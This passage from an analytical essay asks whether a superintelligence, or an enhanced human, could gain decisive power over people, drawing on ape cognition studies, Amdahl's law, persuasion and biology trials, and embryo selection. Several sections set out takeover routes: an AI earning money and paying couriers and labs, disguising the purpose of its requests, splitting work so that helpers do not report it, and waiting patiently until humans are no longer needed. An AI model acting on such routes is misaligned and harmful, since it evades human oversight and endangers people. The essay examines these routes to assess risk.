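The children and the chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks. On the social tasks, the children scored about twice as high as either species of ape, and by far the largest difference was in copying a solution that someone had just shown them. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results support the second account, not the idea that humans differ from apes only in general intelligence.

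The tie on the physical tasks doesn't show that adult humans reason about objects no better than chimpanzees do. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the researchers chose children of an age at which their physical skills roughly match those of chimpanzees, according to the journal *Science*, quoted in Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007). Participants could also score by guessing on 90 per cent of the physical tasks, against 33 per cent of the social ones, and guessing tends to hide differences between species. The experiment does show that children's social skills are already far ahead of chimpanzees' at that age.

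Herrmann and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the special human ability may be to understand hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. The children beat both ape species on the three causal tasks that did not involve handling a tool. Such an ability would be closer to what most people mean by intelligence. They also acknowledge that humans designed and ran all the tests, though they found no sign that this explained the gap.

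Later researchers have given similar tests to other animals. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that monkeys do about as well as apes, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* makes a similar claim about ravens. Either general intelligence varies less among these animals than people suppose, or the battery is too coarse to measure it. In either case, nobody can use the ape and human scores to extrapolate to a superintelligence.

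### Modern brains without modern power

The experiment fits an objection from the study of cultural evolution. Humans had brains much like ours long before they had much power. David Chapman writes in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He says that the technologies that made the difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and that the great increases in power since the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from greater innate intelligence.

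Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist, gives the fullest version of this argument in *The Secret of Our Success*. One of his cases is the expedition of Burke and Wills, who became stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. They were intelligent men, but they died in a place where Aboriginal people had lived for a very long time. They ate nardoo, a fern that was a local staple, but did not prepare it in the way that makes it safe. The local people had learned the method from their elders, rather than each working it out through greater intelligence.

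On this view, chimpanzees are at our mercy because humans have accumulated knowledge, tools and organisation that no individual could have produced. A single mind, however intelligent, would not automatically have anything comparable, so greater intelligence might give it much less power than the comparison suggests.

Chapman overstates the history. Hunter-gatherers without writing or metal settled every continent except Antarctica, while chimpanzees stayed in the forests and woodlands of equatorial Africa. But the main point still holds, because those hunter-gatherers also depended on clothing, boats and weapons that they had learned from others how to make.

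Intelligence still matters even if the objection is right. Chimpanzees have something like culture. Goodall and Hamburg report that young ones learn to fish for termites by watching their mothers, and that when researchers at the Yerkes Laboratory taught one adult to use a tap, every other member of the colony learned from him and from each other. But chimpanzees seem to lack the steady improvement that turns a stick into a bow over many generations. Some difference between human and ape minds made that improvement possible. So the cultural account suggests something more like a threshold than a smooth scale on which more intelligence always means proportionally more power, and nobody knows whether there is another threshold above us.

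### An AI would not start from nothing

An AI that learned from human writing, as language models do, would not be in Burke's position, because it would start with much of the knowledge that took people thousands of years to build. The cultural objection works well against a superintelligence that has to reinvent agriculture, but no one is planning to build that kind.

AIs could also share what they learn far more easily than people can. If a surgeon needs ten years of training, a thousand surgeons need ten thousand years in total, because each has to learn separately. Once one program has learned a skill, it can be copied to others. Turing saw part of this in 1951, when he remarked that thinking machines would not die and could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits".

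Muehlhauser and Bostrom explain how the number of such minds might rise suddenly. If computers keep getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence stays out of reach, then by the time someone writes it there will be a *computing overhang*, a large stock of cheap hardware on which the program can run immediately. Copies of the AI could soon outnumber people. As well as thinking faster than people, they might communicate faster and coordinate their goals better. If human power comes from many minds that learn from one another, the cultural account would be a reason to expect more power from AI, not less, because the copies would form a society with more members and better communication than ours.

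An enhanced human has only half of this advantage. They could read the same books as everyone else, and faster, but could not copy themselves and would still have to teach other people by talking and writing.

The reply has limits even for AI. Inherited knowledge can only bring an AI level with humanity, which already has it. To pull ahead, the AI would have to add to that knowledge faster than people do, and some of what it needed would not be written down anywhere. Copies of one program may also share its mistakes, whereas human experts make different ones.

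People could also learn from the AI, just as the female in the bushes learned about the boxes. Whether they could keep up would depend on what kind of superiority it had. Goodall and Hamburg describe tests in which an experimenter repeatedly showed a chimpanzee how to break off a splinter of wood with a hand axe. She never tried to use the axe that way, and kept tearing at the wood with her hands and teeth. If a superintelligence were what Vinge called strongly superhuman, human scientists might learn as little from watching its methods. But Goodall and Hamburg warn against concluding much from one animal, and mention an orangutan that did learn to chip a flake from a stone and cut string with it.

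### Could humans bargain?

A chimpanzee cannot negotiate with people for two reasons. First, it has no language in which to make an agreement. Second, it has little to offer or withhold that would make people want one. Humans could talk to a superintelligence, and it would understand them very well, so only the second problem matters. An agent that can take what it wants does not need to trade for it. For much the same reason, Hume thought that rough equality of power was a condition of justice.

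The ancestors of gorillas did not design humans or choose what humans would care about. Muehlhauser and Bostrom point out that people, by contrast, will create their own successors, so they may be able to influence those successors' goals. Even if people can't bargain with a superintelligence after its release, they may still settle the most important terms beforehand by deciding what to build and whether to release it. The comparison is therefore more worrying for people who expect to work out the terms later.

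The comparison supports the limited conclusion that a large enough gap in power can leave the weaker side with no say in what happens to it. The apes in Herrmann's experiment, for example, lived in two African sanctuaries and a care centre in Indonesia, where people fed them, looked after them and decided whether they would take part in experiments. They lived well by the standards of captivity. Elsewhere, people hunt apes and clear their forests. The gap in power is the same in both places, but the apes' lives differ because the people around them want different things, so we cannot use the comparison to predict how a superintelligence would treat us.

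The comparison with chimpanzees also can't show how large the gap between a superintelligence and everyone else would be. Muehlhauser and Bostrom's image of a base camp on a mountainside illustrates their belief about the limits of intelligence, and we can't infer how far something could surpass humans from how far humans surpass apes. Nor can the comparison show how quickly the gap would open. Human and chimpanzee ancestors separated about six million years ago, and the gap in power opened so slowly that no generation of apes could have done anything about it. The gap between a superintelligence and everyone else might open within weeks or over decades.

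## How much could a superior mind do in a world that runs on human labour and slow experiments?

A superintelligence with terrible aims would be harmless if it had no means of carrying them out. The comparison with chimpanzees leaves open how much power a superior mind would have. Sceptics point out that thinking alone doesn't change the physical world, and that somebody still has to dig ore, pour concrete and wait for cells to grow.

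The writers who fear such a mind expect it to have several advantages over people. It could think faster and, if it ran on computers, copy itself onto more of them. It could reason better, making fewer mistakes and finding plans no human would think of. It could also be more persuasive, and better at writing software and breaking into it, which matters because software now runs so much else. In the post that Munkittrick answered in 2011, Anissimov added that an advanced AI would work around the clock, run automated experiments in parallel and invent machines that reproduce themselves.

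### Thinking time and calendar time

Speed is the easiest of these advantages to put into numbers. The mind in Vinge's example thinks a million times faster than a person. If it were chatting online with someone who took 95 seconds to type each message, it would have the equivalent of three years to think about each reply.

Thinking faster doesn't make cells grow faster. If a culture needs ten days to grow, the mind could think for 27,000 subjective years in that time and still not know the result. A factory that takes two years to build will still take about two years, unless slow or careless planning accounts for some of that time.

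How much speed helps therefore depends on how much of a project consists of thinking. Suppose that thinking takes up a share *f* of the time, and that the mind thinks *s* times as fast as people do. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster the whole project goes:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If thinking takes up half the time a project needs, even an infinitely fast mind can only make it twice as fast. The limit is ten times as fast if thinking takes up 90 per cent of the time, and a hundred times if it takes up 99 per cent. A mind that thinks a million times faster gets results a million times faster only if the work consists entirely of thinking, which is nearly true of mathematics but not of road-building.

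Copying a mind or improving its reasoning may help more than speeding it up. Copies can run many experiments at once, if they have enough laboratories and the experiments don't depend on one another. When each experiment depends on the last, a mind that reasons better may need fewer of them. Twenty ten-day experiments in a row take 200 days however fast the mind thinks, but a mind that chose its experiments well enough to need only five would finish in 50. So in a laboratory, what Vinge called strong superhumanity, which includes better thinking, could be more useful than weak superhumanity, which is only faster thinking.

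In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about every existing paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's, he says, would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He argues that simulations run faster than the real thing only because they leave something out, so somebody still has to check them against the real thing at its own pace. Kelly concedes that AI will speed up science significantly, but he doesn't expect instant discoveries. He also thinks a clever machine would need experiments, data and trial and error to design a cleverer one.

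Kelly also doubts that any single mind will exceed people in nearly every field. He thinks intelligence has many dimensions and that a mind built to be good at some will be worse at others. Machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, he notes, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. Even if he is right, a group of specialised programs working together could have the combined abilities of a general mind, much as a company can do things that none of its employees could do alone.

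His point about experiments is stronger, but slow experiments limit discovery more than harm. An agent that wants to cure ageing has to discover things nobody knows. But people already know how to make nuclear weapons and have made thousands of them, so an agent that wants to kill huge numbers of people might need access to those weapons more than new science.

Slow processes also hold up the people who would have to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. It estimates that, if trends at the time continued, the number of AI systems companies could run would grow about 25-fold a year, as the amount of hardware grew 2.5-fold and running costs fell tenfold. Progress would be fastest in fields such as mathematics and computer science and slower in drug development, where experiments take time, while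 human decisions would hardly speed up.

The same paper illustrates this by imagining the events of the past century happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a different course, "filled with far more risks". A superintelligence might find a year's wait for a factory very long, but a government would have only that year to notice the factory, agree on what it was for and act.

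### Intelligence and power

Munkittrick made the physical objection most bluntly. He pointed out that before Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, could start a nuclear war, its makers had to make two irrational decisions at once. They put a brand-new AI on the military network and linked it to an army of robots. On a closed network it would have been stuck. Launching all the missiles would also have destroyed the infrastructure that kept it running, so an AI with any sense of self-preservation would not have done it.

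He found it preposterous that the clever scientists who built an AI would let it trick them into freeing it. Even if it tricked a few of them, he could not see what they could give it. It would need a fully automated economy, which even the most brilliant AI could not create overnight.

The argument from self-preservation has some force. But self-preservation restrains only agents that need to survive to get what they want, and an AI carrying out a murderous person's instructions might not need to. It also restrains an agent only while it still needs people, and a patient agent could help them build robots and wait until it no longer did. Munkittrick gives good reason to doubt a sudden takeover, but much weaker reason to doubt one that takes ten years. He was also right that somebody would have to choose to connect a new AI to everything, but whoever releases an agent has made at least part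 of that choice.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the objection more general. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that to understand AI's effects, we should study power instead of intelligence, where power means the ability to modify one's environment. An extremely capable system can have very little power, as with a chess program that beats every human but controls only the pieces. They also count the ability to use tools as part of human intelligence, so they think AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them. In a passage quoted by Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive, they predict that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI.

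*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later companion to the essay, argues that self-improvement would do little to change this, because many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI. Rewriting its own code does not give a program a bank account, a laboratory or a licence to fly aircraft.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right to separate capability from power, but that does not make release safe. The guide adds that the limits should be external, but this is partly a recommendation, and people can ignore it. An owner who gives an agent money and an internet connection gives it power. An agent can also use its capability to gain power, as a good trader makes money and a good adviser gains influence over everyone who follows the advice. The real disagreement is about how much capability it takes to get a given amount of power, and whether people would notice and object as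 an agent gained it.

### Where extra intelligence stops helping

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to become extremely powerful but accepts much of the sceptics' case. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help when it has run out of planes. He suggests asking, in the same way, how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and over what timescale.

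Amodei lists five things that can hold back a very intelligent agent. Processes in the outside world take time, and many experiments have to follow one another, so a project such as curing cancer may have a minimum length that intelligence can't reduce. The data the agent needs may not exist. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. People get in the way through laws, habits and institutions. Finally, no agent can break the laws of physics.

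He expects AI to get round some of these limits over time, for instance by inventing a test in a dish that replaces a slower one on live animals. Even with the limits, he thinks AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. Amdahl's law gives the same tenfold speed-up for an extremely fast mind if a tenth of the work can't be hurried, so change could be very rapid despite severe bottlenecks.

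The limits that come from people are also weaker for a dangerous agent. Amodei is describing an AI that won't break laws or hurt anyone to get results. Clinical trials, for example, are slow partly because researchers have to protect the participants. An agent that didn't care about them could skip those precautions if it could find somewhere to run the trial.

### Talking people round

An agent without hands could still get a lot done if people did what it asked. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since reported four experiments on a related question, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

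In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

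Randomly chosen online workers moved people's ratings by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the top performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems moved ratings by about 13 points, and nearly half of the people who had opposed a position ended up supporting it after talking to an AI. After eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, 43 of the debaters reached 9.7 points, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

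The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, whereas the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

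So the AI's lead in these experiments resembles weak superhumanity, since it came from saying more in less time. A superintelligence might also understand people better than any human does, but we can't tell from these results how much more persuasive that would make it.

Participants in the fourth experiment received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. These persuaders increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

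These effects mostly faded. Among people the researchers surveyed again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Giving a few pence to a children's charity is very different from helping with mass murder. The participants had also volunteered for paid research and had little to lose by changing their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that identity checks on messaging systems may prevent an AI from reaching the people it wants to persuade. But an agent that wants someone to post a parcel this afternoon does not need the persuasion to last ten months.

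An agent could also approach a very large number of people, but this would expose it. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree to do something obviously terrible. A million conversations would produce 100 accomplices and 999,900 people who had refused. If only one in a thousand of those who refused went to the police, there would be about a thousand witnesses. Even a very persuasive agent would do better to hide the purpose of its requests.

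### Clumsy hands and unread code

The best evidence on whether AI can overcome a lack of physical skill comes from biology. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the participants, 77 could use the internet and the leading language models of the time, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

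Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 40 per cent would succeed with AI and 19 per cent without it. The AI group got further through most of the intermediate steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

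With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

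The participants struggled for at least two reasons. The models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and materials, and a more capable system would make fewer such mistakes. The participants also lacked hands-on experience, which better written advice may not supply, but a superintelligence could avoid much of this problem if it could hire an experienced technician. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for frontier AI. The trial was easier than real life in one respect, since it gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which an agent would have to build, rent or borrow.

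Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that most of an AI's advantage is lost even in software, which takes no manual skill to write. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier.

Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work on their own, produced about 17 times as many lines of code and 180 per cent more commits (saved batches of changes). But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and put out only 30 per cent more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps from the middle of 2025 but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

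Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links. If the stages of production depend on one another, the slowest stage limits the result, and the slow stages here were the ones that still needed people. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*, which is zero when the inputs can't replace each other at all. The researchers estimate it at 0.25 for AI output and human effort. To see what that implies, suppose that AI output *A* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and count equally:

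output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. Doubling *A* raises output by 21 per cent, and making *A* infinite raises it by only 26 per cent, because the same amount of human effort has to deal with all of it. The equal weights are invented, but the low limit follows from the estimated elasticity of 0.25.

This is good evidence against the idea that a large increase in machine work automatically produces a large increase in results. But it applies poorly to a released agent. Much of the human effort in the study goes into checking what the AI has written before it becomes part of a product, and nobody approves each step a released agent takes. The lack of users would not matter much either, since a program can break into a computer without the owner choosing to use it. During tests in 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations.

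### Other people's hands

The reader who answered Munkittrick in 2011 thought that an AI could earn money online and pay people to do its physical work. Couriers, freelancers, machine shops and contract laboratories already take orders from customers they never meet, and they have little reason to ask what an ordinary order is for. An agent that was good at software or trading could probably earn enough to pay them, so it wouldn't have to persuade anyone to help.

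People will also do dangerous work without knowing what it is for. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge in Tennessee helped to enrich uranium for the first atomic bomb, and most of them learned the purpose of their work only after the attack on Hiroshima. But a new weapon can take a great deal of labour. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its height and took about three years. The American government funded it and discouraged questions, yet Soviet spies still found out about it. An agent without a state's support would struggle to hide a project that large.

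The more people a plan needs, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *q* of noticing something wrong and reporting it, the chance that nobody does is (1 − q)ⁿ. With *q* at 2 per cent, a plan that needs ten people has an 82 per cent chance of going unreported, and one that needs 200 has less than a 2 per cent chance. A superintelligence could reduce *q* by choosing its helpers carefully and dividing the work into parts that each look innocent. Reducing *n* would be harder if the plan needed a lot of digging, building or shipping.

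An agent might not need to hide or hire anyone if people had already put it in charge of their work. Munkittrick's threshold for worry, an economy that runs solely on robot labour, is too high. If a company lets an agent run its purchasing and warehouses, employees will follow the agent's instructions as part of their jobs, and they may not notice an unusual order among thousands of others.

The need for labour and experiments makes it very unlikely that a superintelligence could build a new industrial base or discover a new kind of weapon within days. This need protects much less against harm done with existing weapons or through software, or against an agent that can wait for years. Where it does help, it mostly delays the agent and makes it rely on people who might notice something, so it prevents grave harm only if someone then intervenes.

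## Would an enhanced human be safer than an AI?

Having to hire couriers and wait for cells to grow may slow a superintelligence down, but it could still want to do harm. Many people who would not trust a machine's intentions would more readily trust a person's. An enhanced human would have grown up among other people and would know pain and grief firsthand. Some writers who fear AI therefore see enhancement as the safer way to create a superior mind.

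### Starting with a person

According to the orthogonality thesis, a mind of any intelligence could want almost anything, but existing people's goals cover only a small part of that range, and none of these people wants only to make paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online material, they call humans "pre-aligned". They expect modestly enhanced people to have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. An AI might talk like a person without having a similar architecture or emotions.

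Whoever ran an enhancement programme could also choose whom to enhance. A newly trained AI has only test results to judge it by, but a fifty-year-old candidate has a long record, and her former employees could describe how she behaved when she had power over them.

If the person chosen for enhancement turned out to be dangerous, she would still be one person who needs sleep and can't copy herself. Her brain would also change slowly, so people who had known her for years could notice a change in her character and stop the treatment.

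A single method of enhancement may not offer all these advantages. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), argues in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that the most feasible way to raise intelligence a lot is for parents to make genetic choices about their future children. With this method, nobody can interview the person or inspect their record before the enhancement. By the time they have a record, decades have passed and nobody can undo the enhancement.

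Having human values doesn't guarantee decency either. Stalin had the same brain architecture as his victims.

### "Based on fang and talon"

Vinge had hoped that enhancing people would be clearly safer than building AI. He also expected it to be easier, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems of building a mind, and he liked the idea that people could take part in what came next. After considering possible projects, from human-computer chess teams to electrodes in the optic nerve, he was sure only that they might give people more options, and he found some of them a little scary.

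Vinge's paper credits an informal reviewer with the point that amplifying the intelligence of individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly changed version, makes the same point without mentioning the reviewer. Vinge's explanation was that humans have inherited a tendency to see competition as deadly. He thought much of this was out of date, because losers now often copy the winners' methods and join their enterprises. A creature built from nothing might lack this tendency, so it could turn out much more benign than one "based on fang and talon".

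Vinge wrote only that a mind built from nothing might be more benign than an enhanced human, and he was right to be cautious. Such a machine wouldn't inherit our hatred of rivals, but it wouldn't inherit our affection for children either, so somebody would have to know how to give it benign aims. Today's language models also aren't built from nothing in Vinge's sense, since they learn from human writing.

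I think his remark about an elite is stronger than his remark about evolution. A small group with abilities that nobody else has might want to protect its position, even if every member had been decent beforehand. *HIA and X-risk part 2* adds that the first large group of enhanced people might form a close community. If they came to think alike, they would be less likely to correct one another's mistakes, and the rest of society might trust them too much.

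Benson-Tilsen proposes making enhancement available to everyone. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he argues that a technology restricted to a few people may help a deviant minority escape society's control, whereas one that reaches everyone also strengthens the majority who restrain them. But some people may refuse enhancement. A reader of his 2026 post *New cause area* imagined that Bulgarians adopted genetic enhancement while Romanians banned it, and predicted from history that the Bulgarians would come to treat the Romanians as inferiors. Benson-Tilsen expects less of a divide, since enhanced children would vary a great deal and grow up in many different places. This is plausible for modest enhancement, where the two groups' abilities would overlap, but no unenhanced person would match a superintelligent one.

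### What Yudkowsky changed his mind about

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, doubted that anyone could upgrade a human mind safely. He pointed out that the parts of the brain work within narrow limits, and that changing the balance of neurotransmitters can be enough to trigger schizophrenia. He therefore questioned whether a person made far more intelligent would stay sane, and thought the danger of madness would grow as the brain moved further from its natural design. He counted a substantially superhuman person as a global catastrophic risk, partly because an evil one might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI.

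Yudkowsky also doubted that human enhancement would arrive before AI. He compared upgrading a brain to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747. Anyone who understood flight well enough to do that could more easily build the aeroplane. Similarly, anyone who understood the brain well enough to make it superintelligent could probably build an AI sooner. AI also had a potential advantage because engineers could design it from the start to improve itself stably, with wide margins of safety. The brain did not evolve to do this. He was not confident that AI would be safer than enhancement, but he objected to people who assumed the opposite.

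By 2023 he was calling for a halt to the training of more powerful AI and recommending human enhancement as one of the few hopes left. He still thought some forms of enhancement, such as upgrading copies of brains on computers, were quite dangerous, but far less so than AI.

Yudkowsky seems to have changed his mind about AI more than about people. In 2006 he compared an enhanced human with a machine that careful engineers might one day design. The AI companies of the 2020s instead trained their systems, and nobody fully understood the results. He and Soares describe this as growing an AI rather than building one. His earlier doubts about the sanity of heavily altered humans may still be correct even if AI is more dangerous.

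The two men want enhanced people mainly to solve the *alignment problem*, which is how to make an AI that reliably has the goals its makers intend. They think human researchers are too likely to believe they have solved it when they haven't. Alchemists made a similar mistake about turning lead into gold, but they could fail without killing everyone. People "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and might reach a point where the ideas they expected to work did work.

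Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't want these researchers to become vast superintelligences. They would start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and place them in an institution with good incentives. Even then, they call it "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab. They also think the work might take many researchers years or decades, so governments would first have to stop the race to build superintelligent AI.

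This plan is very different from releasing a superintelligent person without a guardian. It limits how far anyone is enhanced, places the enhanced people within an institution and requires somebody to enforce a worldwide halt. If it succeeded, its researchers would eventually build a superintelligent AI, and everyone else would have to rely on their judgement that it was safe. Good had hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would tell people how to control it. Yudkowsky and Soares would ask slightly cleverer humans instead, which is more sensible, but ordinary people might still be unable to check the answer.

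### How much cleverer?

The safety argument for enhanced humans is strongest when the enhancement is small, so it helps to know how much intelligence the available methods could add. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014) estimated the effect of selecting the embryo with the highest genetically predicted IQ from several embryos of one couple.

IQ tests are scaled so that the average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the usable genetic differences among one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which means that about two thirds of the embryos fall within 7.5 points of the couple's average. The expected gain over a random choice is then

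gain = r × 7.5 × m(n)

Here *n* is the number of embryos, and m(n) is how far, on average, the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, in standard deviations. It is about 1.54 for ten draws. *r* is the correlation between the test's prediction and the true genetic value, so it equals 1 for a perfect test. A test that captures a tenth of the genetic variation has an *r* of about 0.32, the square root of 0.1. The middle column below matches Shulman and Bostrom's estimates, and the last column applies the formula to the weaker test.

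| Embryos to choose from | Gain with a perfect test (IQ points) | Gain if the test captures a tenth of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 7.7 |

Real tests have been closer to the last column. In 2025 the geneticist Shai Carmi told *The Wall Street Journal* that selecting from ten embryos would raise IQ by three or four points on average. Companies have claimed more; *The Guardian* reported in 2024 that Heliospect was advertising a gain of more than six points. Any child chosen with these tests would still be very young, so nobody has been able to check the predictions against adult abilities.

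A couple can't easily produce a thousand embryos, and the table shows that a thousand would not help enormously. With a perfect test, going from ten embryos to a hundred adds about seven points, and going from a hundred to a thousand adds less than six.

Shulman and Bostrom also considered selection over several generations in a laboratory. Technicians would make eggs and sperm from the stem cells of a chosen embryo, combine them into new embryos and choose again, without waiting for anyone to grow up. They estimated that picking the best of ten embryos for five generations might raise IQ by up to 65 points, and ten generations by up to 130, though they warned of diminishing returns. Researchers have made eggs and sperm from stem cells in mice, but doing this safely in humans is much harder.

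*HIA and X-risk part 2* calls a gain of 30 or 50 points strong amplification. One commenter on the essay guesses that this could become technically possible within five to ten years with $200 million to $1 billion in spending. Another guesses about fifty years, partly because researchers would have to wait for one cautiously modified generation to grow up before trying anything bolder. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* on timing says genetic enhancement would do almost nothing to reduce the danger from AI if AI reached general human ability within 15 years, because the children would still be too young to help.

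Even strong amplification would not usually produce a superintelligence. Someone who went from an IQ of 100 to 150 would join the roughly one person in 2,300 who already scores that high on the standard scale. Societies already live with such people, and most of them are harmless. Someone who would otherwise have scored 150 might become more capable than anyone alive, but this wouldn't show that they *greatly* exceeded the best humans in nearly every field. If a gain close to the estimated 130 points were possible, it would produce someone beyond all human experience, and we could learn very little about them from an IQ score. Seeing modest enhancement go well would not show us how such a person would behave.

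### Would cleverer people make the world safer?

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the *reversal test* in 2006 as a check on people's attachment to the way things are. If someone thinks that raising and lowering some quantity, such as human intelligence, would both be bad, they should explain why the present level happens to be best.

Benson-Tilsen applies the test to the danger from AI. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger, and that it is implausible that humanity's present intelligence is exactly the safest level, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce it. He acknowledges that this isn't really a proof.

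His own sequel suggests a reply, which is that the present level of human ability may be special simply because today's institutions have adapted to it. Similarly, a greenhouse thermostat's present setting can be best for the plants inside, even if nobody chose it for them, because the plants that did badly at that setting are gone. Rapid change in ability in either direction could disrupt society's capacity to regulate dangerous technology.

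The test also concerns modest changes that affect people in general. Even if giving everyone a few extra points would make the world safer, giving everyone a hundred might not, and giving the whole increase to one person might not either. Releasing a superintelligent human would create a large gap between that person and everyone else, and someone can accept every step of Benson-Tilsen's argument and still think this gap would be disastrous.

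In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity* (2008), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that extra intelligence can be dangerous even when many people share it. They say scientific progress keeps making weapons of mass destruction easier to produce, so a small group or a single deranged person may eventually be able to use them. Cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress. Unless people also became morally better, more of them would have the means to cause mass harm, while the number willing to do so would stay much the same.

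As a rough illustration, suppose that one person in a million is clever enough to design some terrible weapon, and that this ability follows the same bell curve as IQ. If everyone gained 15 points, about 87 in a million could design it. Among eight billion people, the number would rise from 8,000 to nearly 700,000. If one in 100,000 of them was willing to use the weapon, the expected number of people both able and willing would rise from less than one to about seven.

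More people would also be able to design a defence against it. Benson-Tilsen thinks intelligence favours the defenders, because doing good usually takes more understanding than doing harm. Anyone with a knife can injure a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deeply, and what to do afterwards. So more understanding is of little use to people who already know enough to do harm, but it may greatly help those who want to do good.

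Persson and Savulescu's *Unfit for the Future* (2012) also stresses that harming is easier than helping, but draws the opposite lesson: if harm is easy, a few malicious people are enough to cause it. Which lesson applies depends on the kind of harm. Extra intelligence mostly helps prevent harms that almost anyone can already cause. But when a harm is just beyond the ability of the people who would like to cause it, extra intelligence may enable them to do so before anyone has invented a defence. A superintelligent person could probably cause harms of this second kind that nobody else had thought of.

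Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that research on cognitive enhancement also has advantages, and they don't conclude that it must stop. They say that if it continues, research on improving people's moral character must go with it, though they thought effective biological methods for this were probably a long way off. One reader of *New cause area* suggested that a charity could offer free cognitive enhancement only to people who also accepted a moral upgrade, but admitted that somebody would have to define moral improvement. Another problem is that the people whose moral improvement matters most could buy cognitive enhancement elsewhere.

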